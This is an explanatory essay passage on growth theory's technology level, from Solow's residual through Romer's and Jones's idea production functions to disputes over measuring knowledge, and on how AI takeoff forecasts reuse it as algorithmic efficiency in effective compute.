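# The technology level in growth theory as a model for effective compute in AI takeoff forecasts

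## The technology level in growth theory from Solow to Jones, 1957–1995

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Its models treat machines and workers as countable inputs, and most of them combine what a society knows about production into one number, the technology level, written A. Better seeds and better factory layouts both raise A. Forecasters of AI takeoff, a possible period of very fast progress once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, have adopted both A and economists' equations for it. In their models, A is the quality of AI software, and it multiplies computing power much as the economists' A multiplies labour.

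Robert Solow showed in 1957 how to measure the technology level, A. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained where it comes from. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model because its predictions did not fit the record of the industrial countries.

### Solow's residual

An aggregate production function gives the output of a whole economy from its total capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and its total labour. A common version is

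Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes on Solow's paper, gives the two assumptions behind the exponents. Firms pay each input its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of it, and returns to scale are constant, so that doubling K and L doubles Y. On those assumptions each exponent equals the share of national income that the input earns, and capital earns roughly a third. The exponents are also elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, so 1% more capital raises output here by a third of 1%.

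Nobody can observe A, so Solow estimated its growth by subtraction. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. With a weight of one-third on capital and two-thirds on labour, capital contributes 1 percentage point of the output growth and labour about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points or so are attributed to growth in A. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, and they call the level of A calculated from such residuals total factor productivity, or TFP.

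For the United States, the residual was very large. In the 1950s, as Romer recalls, economists attributed almost all of the rise in output per hour to technological change. Later work attributed more of it to growth in the effective amounts of labour and capital. The revision shows that the residual's accuracy as a measure of technology depends on how well statisticians measure everything else. If they count hours of work but ignore increases in workers' schooling, the effect of that schooling ends up in A.

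The subtraction also does not explain why A rises. Solow recognised that economic forces might drive technical change, according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, an essay on the history of the subject, but his model took the growth rate of A as given.

### Effective labour and effective compute

In the equation above, a 10% rise in A yields 10% more output in a small economy or a large one, with many machines per worker or few. Economists call such an improvement neutral. They also use the word when the multiplier belongs to a single input, as in

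Y = K^(1/3) · (A · L)^(2/3)

The product A · L is effective labour. A hundred workers with A at 2 produce what two hundred would have produced with A at 1, so the model treats them as two hundred. Because A now acts only through labour's two-thirds, it has to rise by 2% to account for the same residual of 1.3 points. Effective labour in the example then grows by 3% (1% from more labour, 2% from A), exactly as fast as capital and output. The match comes from the numbers in the example, but it illustrates a general result. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that an economy that saves enough settles on a path where capital, effective labour and output all grow at one rate, and where wages per person grow as fast as the multiplier on labour. (They write that multiplier B, and keep A for a multiplier on capital.)

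Effective compute applies the same construction to AI by multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a newer method reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance as an older one. If a laboratory uses 10^25 operations in a training run, with methods three times as efficient as those of a base year, the run counts as 3 × 10^25 effective operations, because the old methods would have needed that many to produce an equally good model.

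The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the AI research group Epoch AI, defines an "effective FLOP" in this way, as physical compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI's effects on the whole economy, uses S for software efficiency, the number of effective operations that one raw operation is worth. In GATE, a dollar spent on hardware buys about 10^18 operations a year for small purchases, so if S is 3, it buys about 3 × 10^18 effective operations a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the economists' letter, A, for the multiplier that "scales training compute to effective compute".

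An early estimate of effective compute comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency had improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They interpreted this figure as how much more compute it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by enlarging the systems of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They called this part of their paper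 more speculative than the rest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later estimated a faster pace for language models, with the compute requirement halving roughly every eight months.

The AI multiplier, algorithmic efficiency, has one advantage over Solow's TFP, which is calculated as a residual. Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency in an experiment, by training the old and new methods to the same score and comparing the compute each uses. The result still depends on choices such as how long the old method is trained. AlexNet's original training passed over its images 90 times, but the network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes. Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's designers had stopped there.

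### Why ideas are nonrival

Economists call a machine a rival good because only one factory can use it at a time. The machine's design is nonrival, since any number of factories can use it at once. Romer treated nonrivalry as the defining property of technology and distinguished technology from skill. A skill such as the ability to add is tied to a person, who can be in only one place, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A skill is also lost when its owner dies, whereas a design can outlive everyone who worked on it, so the stock of designs can grow without limit. Jones illustrates nonrivalry with the opening bars of Beethoven's Fifth, which one person can play without stopping anyone else from playing them.

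Nonrivalry changes the arithmetic of production. In Romer's example a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output of storage it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Now suppose the firm had doubled the engineering time as well, and that 20,000 hours would have given it a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Two factories would then turn out 200,000 of the larger drives, which is three times the original storage for twice the inputs. In symbols, with X for the rival inputs and A for the designs,

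F(A, 2X) = 2 · F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2 · F(A, X)

Returns to scale are constant in the rival inputs alone and increasing in all inputs together. Firms therefore cannot fund research under perfect competition. A firm that sold its drives at marginal cost would cover its factory and production wages but have nothing left to pay the engineers who designed them, so in Romer's model each inventor receives a patent and earns a monopoly profit.

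For the growth of a whole economy, it matters more that every worker can use the same idea. An economy needs a million computers to make a million workers more productive with them, but it needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, as Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. This is why A is not divided by the number of workers in any of these equations.

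*GATE* treats training an AI model as a fixed cost that produces a nonrival good, the model's weights (the numbers a network learns), which a company can copy to all the machines it owns. Training methods are also nonrival. A new algorithm makes every chip already in the data centre more productive, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips the company has yet to buy. *GATE*'s equations include this difference.

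### Romer's equation and constant growth

Solow's model left the growth of A unexplained. Romer supplied an idea production function, an equation for how fast A rises given the research effort and the level that A has already reached:

dA/dt = δ · H · A

In his model, A is "a count of the number of designs", each for a different kind of capital good. The left side is the number of new designs per year. H is the human capital in research, roughly the number of researchers weighted by their education, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

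A appears on the right side because researchers learn from what already exists. An engineer today may have spent as long at school as one a century ago, but can also draw on the problems solved since then. Patents do not prevent this learning. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop others from making the widget, but not from reading the patent and using what they learn to design something else.

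Take a hundred researchers, and let δ be 0.0002. If the economy has 1,000 designs, they add 20 in a year. Once it has 2,000, the same hundred people add 40. Growth is 2% a year in both cases, and dividing the equation by A shows why it stays there:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · H

A fixed number of researchers gives a constant rate of growth, for ever. Two hundred researchers give 4%, also for ever.

This result holds only because the exponent of A is exactly one. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If researchers' productivity rose slightly less than in proportion to the stock of past designs, researchers would move into manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer thought that whether research opportunities were running out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle. He chose an exponent of one partly because it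 simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities were diminishing.

### Jones's equation

In Romer's equation, the growth rate, δH, is proportional to the number of researchers. If the population grows by 1% a year and a constant fraction of it does research, δH also grows by 1% a year, so an economy that starts at 2% growth reaches 4% after seventy years and 8% after another seventy. In *Growth*, a short review of these models, Jones (1998) calls this the scale effect and points out that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

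The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had increased more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but productivity growth had not risen with it. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for a century and a half. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, turned this observation into a general test. Because US growth rates show no large persistent changes, the cause of long-run growth in a model must show none either, unless several such changes happen to cancel out. Many models based on research effort failed this test. Michael Kremer, however, had found the scale effect consistent with a much longer record, population data going back to one million BC. Jones replied that the same data are also consistent with his own equation.

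With L for research labour, that equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

or, after division by A,

(dA/dt) / A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

λ, the duplication parameter, is the elasticity of new ideas to research effort at a given time. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. When it is 0.5 they have only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them work on the same problem and find the same answer.

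β, the difficulty parameter, says how fast proportional improvements in A get harder to find as A rises. With β at zero (and λ at one) the equation is Romer's. For β between zero and one, old ideas still help researchers to find new ones, so that more arrive each year, but not enough more to keep up the percentage rate of growth. At exactly one the stock makes no difference, and a given team adds the same amount to A every year. Above one, the easy discoveries have gone and the team adds less each year than the year before. Jones later put β at roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole, assuming a λ of 1. At that value, each time A doubles, the growth rate that a given team can achieve falls to an eighth.

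The long-run rate of growth follows in two lines. Let research labour grow at a steady rate n, and let g be the growth rate of A. For g to stay constant, the right side of the second equation has to stay constant. L^λ grows at the rate λn, and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg, so the two must cancel:

λn − βg = 0, which gives g = λn/β

Growth in A also tends towards this rate from above or below. If A grows faster than λn/β, research becomes harder faster than the research force expands, so growth slows. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

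If λ = 1, β = 3 and research labour grows by 4% a year, A grows by 4/3%, or about 1.3%, a year, which is also the residual in the earlier example. With more duplication, say λ = 0.75, A would grow by 1% a year. The table shows the growth rate of A after 25 years under both versions of the equation, each starting at 1.3% with λ = 1.

| Research labour | β = 0 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| stays fixed | 1.3% | 0.7% |
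| doubles at the start, then stays fixed | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| grows by 4% a year | 3.6% | 1.3% |

In the right-hand column, a fixed number of researchers still raises A every year, but by a shrinking percentage. Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up growth temporarily and leaves A at a higher level. If the number of researchers was already growing steadily and keeps growing at the same rate after the doubling, A ends up 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times what it would otherwise have been. The exponent is the ratio λ/β. Takeoff forecasters call this ratio the returns to research, r, and interpret it as the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

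A research subsidy therefore makes a country richer but does not raise its long-run growth rate. Lasting growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and that number cannot outgrow the population indefinitely. With the same parameters and research labour growing by only 1% a year, A would grow by 0.3% a year. Jones takes the possibility of a slowdown seriously because, by his accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue for ever. In the takeoff models, AI systems do the research, so the research force can grow along with A and is no longer limited by population.

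Other economists removed the scale effect while keeping β = 0. In models by Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others, a larger population supports a larger variety of products, so each product has as many researchers as before and the growth rate does not change. Jones objected that this works only if variety rises exactly in proportion to population. The scale effect returns if variety rises slightly more slowly, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth, as in his own model. He wrote that without estimates of the parameters, nobody could say which class of models describes growth best.

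### What a single A assumes

Jones wrote his equation for the productivity of whole economies. *GATE* takes its software equation from him and calls the framework flexible enough for more specific technologies. Anyone who uses the equation for AI software also accepts four assumptions.

1. Someone can measure A. Inside Romer's model this is easy, because A is a number of designs. In national statistics A is a residual, which need not move with any count of ideas. Algorithmic efficiency needs a level of performance that both the old and the new method can reach. For abilities that no earlier system had, Hernandez and Brown warn, the comparison can yield an astronomical number without much meaning.

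2. A has one dimension. A threefold gain in efficiency has to be threefold in a small training run and in a huge one, and it has to mean the same for training a model as for running it. *GATE* lists this among its own limitations: it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses the way in which gains may vary with scale.

3. All research adds to the same stock, and all researchers draw on it. Whether a team works on cheaper training or on better answers from a finished model, its results go into one number and make every other team more productive. Romer assumed that anyone in research has free access to everything already known, and mentioned that one could assume something else about secrecy. A company that keeps its training methods to itself breaks the assumption for everyone outside.

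4. The exponents λ and β stay constant however far A rises. Romer could afford to be relaxed about this, since he was asking what affects growth now, and assumptions about values of A far above the current one had very little effect on the answer. A takeoff forecast is about exactly those values. At 1.3% a year TFP needs about half a century to double. Algorithmic efficiency that doubles every eight months rises more than 30,000-fold in ten years, and the forecast needs λ and β to hold still the whole way.

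## Growth models with more than one kind of technology, from 1969

Economists objected to a single technology level long before forecasters applied one to AI. In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz's *A New View of Technological Change* disputed the assumption that an improvement helps every method of production equally. Later economists split the technology level, A, into a separate level for each input it helps, or into the number of products and the quality of each. Others modelled new ideas as combinations of older ones, but again represented technology with a single number.

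### Improvements that help only one technique

Each point on a production function stands for a particular way of working. A farm with little machinery per worker cuts its wheat with scythes, and a farm with a lot uses combine harvesters. If A rises by 20%, both farms harvest 20% more. Atkinson and Stiglitz found this implausible. As Acemoglu explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014), they expected an improvement to raise the productivity of the technique in use, and perhaps of similar techniques, but not of distant ones. For example, a better scythe does not help a farm that uses combines. They were thinking mainly of workers who learn by doing, but they applied the point to research too, where "the resulting knowledge is specific to one particular process".

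Suppose the scythe farms of a poor country learn to harvest 20% more. A statistician using Solow's method records a 20% rise in TFP. If the country later becomes rich enough to switch to combines, the gain disappears from its output, although no knowledge has been lost. A neutral improvement would have carried over. How much carries over depends on how far improvements spread to neighbouring techniques and how far the economy moves. An economy that adds machines slowly stays close to techniques it has recently improved, so it keeps part of every gain and a single A describes it fairly well. An economy that jumps to a very different technique may lose most of its gains. In effective compute, the size of the training run corresponds to machines per worker, and it has changed very fast.

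Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti worked out a related case in 2001. In their model, all research takes place in rich countries, where skilled workers are plentiful, and poor countries copy the results without paying. Inventors earn nothing from the poor countries, so they design only for the workforce of the rich ones. Both regions have access to the same designs, but measured productivity is higher in the rich countries even after adjusting for their larger stock of capital, so no single worldwide A fits both.

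Atkinson and Stiglitz had no theory of why firms pay for research on one technique and neglect another. Acemoglu's model of directed technical change (2002) supplied one by granting inventors a monopoly, as Romer had, and letting them choose between two kinds of technology. Write A_H for the machines that skilled workers use and A_L for those that unskilled workers use. New machines for skilled workers arrive at the rate

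dA_H/dt = c · S_H · A_H^((1+d)/2) · A_L^((1−d)/2)

where S_H is the research effort aimed at them, c is a constant, and d, between zero and one, measures how strongly each technology builds on its own past instead of on the other's. A mirror-image equation governs A_L. When skilled workers become more plentiful, technology shifts in their favour. If employers can substitute skilled for unskilled labour easily enough, the shift is so strong that skilled workers' relative wages rise as their numbers grow.

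A model with one A cannot produce that result about wages, but adding a second technology has little effect on the growth rate. The two exponents add up to one, so as long as A_H and A_L grow at the same rate, each equation reduces to Romer's, and a fixed number of researchers produces constant growth. Having two technologies affects growth only while one is growing faster than the other. The same would be true of a set of AI technologies that contribute to one another's progress, provided their exponents also added up to one.

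### More products or better ones

Economists separated the number of products from their quality to rid Romer's model of its scale effect, the link between the number of researchers and the growth rate. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took his solution from Seabury Gilfillan, who noticed in 1935 that inventors often reach the same goal at about the same time by quite different means. Gilfillan found 20 ways to guide a piston rod in a 1901 book and 18 methods of contraception in another. Young reasoned that a larger market might produce more of these alternatives without making any of them improve faster.

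In his model each firm pays for one round of research, sells one product for one period, and then has to invest again. Costs rise steeply with the size of the improvement that the firm attempts. It stops at the point where another 1% of quality would raise its fixed costs by the same percentage as its sales, which gives

q(t) / q(t−1) = (ε − 1) / μ

Here q is quality, ε is the percentage of sales a product loses when its price rises by 1%, and μ measures how steeply the costs rise. If ε is 4 and μ is 2.5, every product improves by 20% from one period to the next. The formula does not include population size. Twice as many customers attract twice as many firms, each of which sells as much as before and still improves its product by 20%. When two identical countries open their borders to each other, both gain access to twice as many products and become richer, but quality rises no faster than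 before.

Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published related models in 1998 and 1999. In these models, growth could continue with a constant population and some policies could raise the growth rate permanently, two conclusions that Jones had given up. In Young's model, a subsidy that refunds a fixed share of every firm's research costs only brings in more firms. To speed up growth, the subsidy has to increase with the size of the improvement.

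The result about subsidies is awkward for forecasts of AI takeoff, because automated researchers would also make research cheaper. If every firm's fixed costs in Young's model fell a thousandfold, there would be a thousand times as many products, each improving at the same rate as before. This result depends on free entry. If only a few firms can enter, for example because others can't afford a competitive training run, new rivals do not compete away the savings, and the existing firms have reason to attempt larger improvements. Young's model seems a better guide to the many companies that build applications on top of AI models than to the few that train the most capable ones.

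### The knife-edge reply

Jones reduced this whole family of models to a few lines of algebra. Let L now stand for the population, let a fraction s of it do research, and let the number of products be L^κ. If the researchers spread themselves evenly over the products, each product has

s · L / L^κ = s · L^(1−κ)

of them. Assume that quality follows Romer's equation inside each product, so that its growth rate is proportional to the number of people working on it:

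growth of quality = δ · s · L^(1−κ)

L drops out only when κ is exactly one, so at any other value the size of the population affects growth. If growth starts at 2% a year and the population rises tenfold, growth rises to 2.5% with κ at 0.9 and falls to 1.6% with κ at 1.1. With κ at zero, which is Romer's case of a fixed number of products, it rises to 20%. Economists call this kind of assumption a knife-edge because the result holds only at a single value.

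Young had conceded part of the point. He derived κ = 1 from assumptions about demand and costs, and he also considered alternatives. If existing products make it cheaper to invent new ones, as in Romer's model, variety grows faster in a larger economy and the scale effect returns. If customers respond less to quality when they have more products to choose from, a larger economy grows more slowly. Young called a scale effect of exactly zero "a knife-edge case" but denied that it was extreme, since the true effect could lie on either side of it.

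The models also need a second exact value. Suppose that improvements get harder to find inside each product, so that β is above zero:

growth of quality = δ · s · L^(1−κ) · A^(−β)

where A is now the quality of a typical product. If the population grows at the rate n, steady growth requires (1−κ)n to equal βg, by the same reasoning that gave Jones's formula for a single stock of ideas. The table shows the growth of quality in the long run.

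| | κ below 1 | κ = 1 | κ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | keeps accelerating (Romer) | constant, whatever the population (Young) | fades to zero |
| β above 0 | settles at (1−κ)n/β (Jones) | fades to zero | fades to zero |

When quality growth fades out, income per person can still rise because variety keeps expanding with the population. Income per person then grows at a rate proportional to n, as in Jones's original model. Young's conclusion holds in only one cell of the table and requires two parameters to take exact values.

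This objection matters less for explaining the past than for forecasting a takeoff, which involves far larger changes in research effort. If a country's population tripled in a century and κ was 0.9, growth would rise from 2% to a little over 2.2%, which is hard to detect in national statistics. A κ of approximately one would therefore be good enough for most historical purposes. But a thousandfold rise in L would double the growth rate if κ were 0.9 and have no effect on it if κ were exactly one.

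In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether β is zero within individual products.

Jones's own theory is open to a similar objection. It needs the number of researchers to grow exponentially, which means that the population must increase in exact proportion to its size. Jones answers that population growth is a historical fact, so a theorist may take it as given. He adds that reproduction is proportional by nature, because twice as many dividing cells produce twice as many new ones. He sees no comparable reason for ideas or schooling to work that way. For rising education to sustain growth by itself, a pupil whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour. A workforce of AI researchers could also grow by copying, though only as fast as its owners could find the compute to run it.

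### Ideas as combinations

These models do not specify what A, or any one of several As, measures. In *Knowledge, Discovery and Growth*, Reiter (2005) represented a person's knowledge as a set of sentences and observed that any measure of such a set would generally have several dimensions, one for each kind of knowledge. He nevertheless used a single number, the count of sentences. He admitted that this might seem "a gross oversimplification", but defended it as easy to connect with growth models that multiply output by one coefficient. The literature on combinations has produced a better defence than convenience.

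Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station cross-pollinating existing plants to get better varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the long-run future of innovation, describes how researchers combine two existing ideas and, with enough effort and some luck, get a new one, which can then be paired with others. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make almost half a million, so there are soon more possible pairs than researchers could examine. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by turning the many possible ones into usable form.

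This changes the explanation of growth more than the forecast. If there are always more untried combinations than people have the resources to develop, the growth rate depends on those resources, not on the number of combinations. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations mattered so little in a theory built on them, and constructed a model in which they matter more.

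### The technology level as the best result of a search

In Jones's model, researchers combine ingredients, which may be materials, components or earlier inventions. A recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes, or about a thousand from ten ingredients, a million from twenty and a trillion from forty. Most recipes are useless. Jones repeats an anecdote in which George Akerlof asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" in response to one of Romer's early talks on the subject.

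Jones treats each recipe's productivity as a random draw from a fixed probability distribution. Producers use only the best recipe that researchers have found so far, and the technology level is that recipe's productivity.

How fast does the best one improve? After K draws, the chance that the next draw beats them all is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the record. Now suppose that the distribution is exponential, with a share e^(−x) of recipes above any productivity x. Setting this share equal to 1/K gives x = ln K. With K = 2^N,

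A ≈ ln(2^N) = N · ln 2 ≈ 0.7 · N

Ten ingredients give an A of about 7, twenty give 14 and forty give 28. The exponential distribution has a thin tail, so very good recipes are extremely rare, and the best of a million is only twice as good as the best of a thousand. The number of recipes increases rapidly as researchers add ingredients, but the rarity of good ones offsets most of that increase, so A rises in proportion to N.

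Jones then assumes that N follows the equation he had proposed for A in 1995:

dN/dt = δ · L^λ · N^(1−β)

where L is research labour once more. Since A is proportional to N, A obeys the same equation with a different constant. The ingredients may differ from one another in any number of ways, and the search may run through trillions of possibilities, yet one number with one equation describes the outcome. This is the best defence of a single A that growth theory has to offer. A does not have to be a count of ideas or a quantity of knowledge. It can be the score of the best recipe known.

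The proportionality is specific to the exponential distribution, and Jones works out how the best of 2^N recipes behaves under several other distributions. The last column gives the difficulty parameter that an observer would find for A, calculated by substituting his results into the equation for N.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of 2^N recipes rises like | Growth of A if N grows at a steady rate | Difficulty parameter for A |
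|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N | same rate as N | β |
| Normal | √N | half the rate of N | 2β |
| Lognormal (thicker tail) | e^√N | keeps accelerating | drifts towards zero as A rises |
| Gompertz (thinner tail) | log N | slows towards zero | rises without limit |

With exponential or normal draws, the combinations add detail but don't change the form of Jones's equation. Normal draws double the difficulty parameter, β, and so halve the returns to research, r. The other two distributions change the forecast because they make β vary. Under the lognormal distribution, r increases as A rises, which favours an explosion. Under the Gompertz distribution, r shrinks towards zero and progress stalls. Over a short stretch of history, all four would look like an equation with a fixed β.

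Jones proves that steady growth in N produces steady growth in A only if the tail belongs to an intermediate class, which includes the exponential and the normal. American growth has been steady for a century and a half, which is some evidence that the tail for the economy as a whole belongs to this class. AI software has no comparably long record, and its researchers may draw from a distribution with a different shape.

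Patent counts test the model more directly. In 1997 Samuel Kortum had already described A as the best of many draws, but without combinations. The number of draws in his model grows at an ordinary exponential rate, so he needed a Pareto distribution, whose thick tail makes excellent ideas much less rare. Each new record is then a large, proportional improvement, and the same number of records every year is enough for steady growth. This matched Kortum's data, in which American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In Jones's model new records are small improvements, so their number has to keep rising. By 2019 American inventors received 186,000 patents a year, and the US Patent Office granted 390,000 in all. Jones calculates that under Kortum's theory the rise in patents would have multiplied economic growth by eight. Changes in patent law since 1980 make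 the comparison less reliable, but academic publications have also grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database, so the evidence favours Jones's model, though not conclusively.

Jones's model has a weak point at the step Weitzman thought would limit growth, the evaluation of new recipes. The forty-first ingredient creates another trillion recipes, and Jones assumes that researchers learn the productivity of them all. He replies that they can dismiss chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible lines of play. If researchers instead had to examine recipes one at a time, K would grow only as fast as the total number of examinations. With exponential draws, A would then increase by a constant amount each year even if the number of researchers grew exponentially, and its percentage growth would fall toward zero. AI researchers who raised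 the total number of recipes examined a thousandfold would add about 7 to A, the same increase that ten more ingredients produce when researchers can judge all their combinations. By this reckoning, faster trial and error would contribute far less to a takeoff than better judgement about what to try.

Jones also assumes that the draws are independent, although two recipes that share 39 of their 40 ingredients probably perform similarly. He expects his result to hold if this similarity falls quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he does not resolve the general case.

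The derivation also assumes that each recipe has a single productivity, and the 1969 objection applies to this assumption. Atkinson and Stiglitz believed that a recipe's productivity depends on how many machines each worker has. If so, the best recipe for poor farms may not be the best for rich ones, and the search would then find a different best recipe for each ratio of machines to workers. Jones's equation still holds when new recipes are combinations of old ones, at least for the intermediate class of distributions, but not when improvements are localized. A single A could describe technology only if each new best recipe were more productive than the old one by the same factor at every ratio of machines to workers. For effective compute, the factor would have to be the same in training runs of every size.

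## Disputes over whether ideas can be measured, 2003–2025

Growth equations, whether they have one technology level or several, require A to be a number that can double, so it must be measured on a cardinal scale, where differences and ratios are meaningful. Runners' finishing times are cardinal, since four hours is twice as long as two, but their finishing positions only show the order in which they finished. In "On 'Measuring' Knowledge in New (Endogenous) Growth Theory", a 2003 chapter in the collection *Old and New Growth Theories*, the economist Ian Steedman objected that growth theorists treat knowledge as cardinal although nobody can measure it that way. If he is right, economists cannot speak of the marginal product of knowledge, and the difficulty parameter, β, has no definite value.

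### Adding up what people know

Heinz Kurz of the University of Graz pursued the same objection in a chapter of Harada, Helmstädter and colleagues (2011), *Studien zur Entwicklung der ökonomischen Theorie XXVI*, a German collection on the history of economics. He grants for the sake of argument that a society has a stock of knowledge, and asks how anyone would calculate it. Adding up what each member knows would count the same piece of knowledge more than once when many people hold it, and some pieces contradict others. If social knowledge means what everyone in the society knows, it is the overlap of what individuals know, not the union. Discarded beliefs are also hard to count, since someone who knows that a theory is false knows something.

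The size of an economy's stock of knowledge depends on how it is counted. If a hundred firms all know the same eight processes and each knows two more that no other firm knows, adding up every firm's processes gives 1,000, counting each distinct process once gives 208, and counting only the processes that all the firms share gives 8. Romer used the first method in his 1986 model, four years before his model with designs. In the 1986 model, this total raises every firm's productivity, in addition to the effect of the firm's own knowledge. Romer also assumed that all the firms know the same things. Kurz asks how the total can then exceed what any single firm knows, and what the firms could learn from one another. He concludes that Romer counted the same knowledge many times.

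Economists often use prices to add up unlike things. Adam Smith and David Ricardo combined skilled and unskilled labour into one quantity using relative wages, which they took to be fairly stable. Kurz knows of no such conversion rate for knowledge. Kenneth Boulding wished for a unit of knowledge in 1966 and suggested calling it the "wit", by analogy with the bit, but four decades later Kurz found the situation essentially unchanged. Romer avoids the problem in his 1990 model by assuming that every design takes the same resources to invent and contributes equally to output, so A can be a whole number. Weitzman likewise counts all combinations of ideas equally.

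*The Appearance of Knowledge in Growth Theory* (Olsson, 2001) criticizes a different confusion, between what is known and a person's knowing it. A machine's manual contains knowledge in the first sense, and a mechanic who can repair the machine has it in the second. Olsson adds that knowledge tends to be uncertain and to develop in jumps, two features that growth theorists had mostly overlooked. *The knowledge economy/society* (Oxley, Walker and colleagues, 2008) found that governments were building policies around a "knowledge economy" that nobody had defined consistently or measured robustly.

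The complaint about units does not apply to algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of two amounts of compute, but the questions about overlap and conflict still do. Suppose every AI laboratory knows a published method that cuts the compute requirement fivefold. One laboratory also has a secret method worth a factor of two, and another has a secret method worth a factor of three, so their efficiencies are 10 and 15. The shared method alone gives 5. A laboratory that knew all three methods might reach 30, or only 15 if the two secret methods did the same job. A forecaster who uses a single A for the whole industry has to choose among these numbers. The choice also affects the growth of A. If A is the efficiency of the best laboratory, it could double when the two laboratories merge, without any new research.

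### A as a device judged by its use

Defenders of growth theory can reply that A was never meant to be an inventory. In a 1996 textbook, Alfred Maußner and Rainer Klump defended the whole aggregate production function as a tool for relating a few economy-wide quantities. They wanted economists to judge it by how well it does this, not by whether it follows from the details of every firm. Milton Friedman had argued more generally in 1953 that a theory should be tested by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. On this view, A needs no unit beyond the output it helps to explain. Jim Devine made a similar point about Steedman on an economists' mailing list. He observed that even behaviourist psychologists sometimes accept variables that nobody can measure, and that the Cambridge school of growth theory, with which he associated Steedman, had many such variables too.

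Kurz answers that the newer growth models have not predicted well enough to justify this leniency. He also doubts that a good fit would prove much. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie had re-examined a well-known study in which Solow's model fitted differences in income between countries, and attributed the fit to accounting. National accounts define output as the sum of wages and profits, so an equation that weights labour and capital by their shares of income can fit closely whatever the technology is.

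The defence seems acceptable for A itself. A multiplier can be useful without corresponding to anything countable, just as the score of the best recipe in Jones's later model is useful although nobody knows how many recipes exist. β needs more support, because forecasters who estimate it in one period and apply it to another assume that it is a lasting feature of research. Under Friedman's test, they must check whether the estimate holds elsewhere.

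### Research productivity in chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues provided the largest body of evidence on this point, first in a working paper of 2017 and then in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Their method is a single division:

research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ effective number of researchers

Romer's equation makes this ratio constant, and Bloom and colleagues tested that hypothesis. To count researchers, they divided spending on research by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of highly educated workers the money could have hired, so that rising salaries are not mistaken for rising research effort.

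For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by TFP growth in each decade and research input by national investment in "intellectual property products", a category that is mainly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. According to the working paper, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity, which is output divided by input, fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The trend paused in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered enough to raise research productivity slightly. According to the 2020 version, as quoted on the website EdCentral, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years "just to sustain constant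 growth in GDP per person".

Research productivity could still be constant for each product despite the national figures, because the extra researchers may all have gone to new products, as in Young's model. Bloom and colleagues therefore also calculated research productivity within narrow fields.

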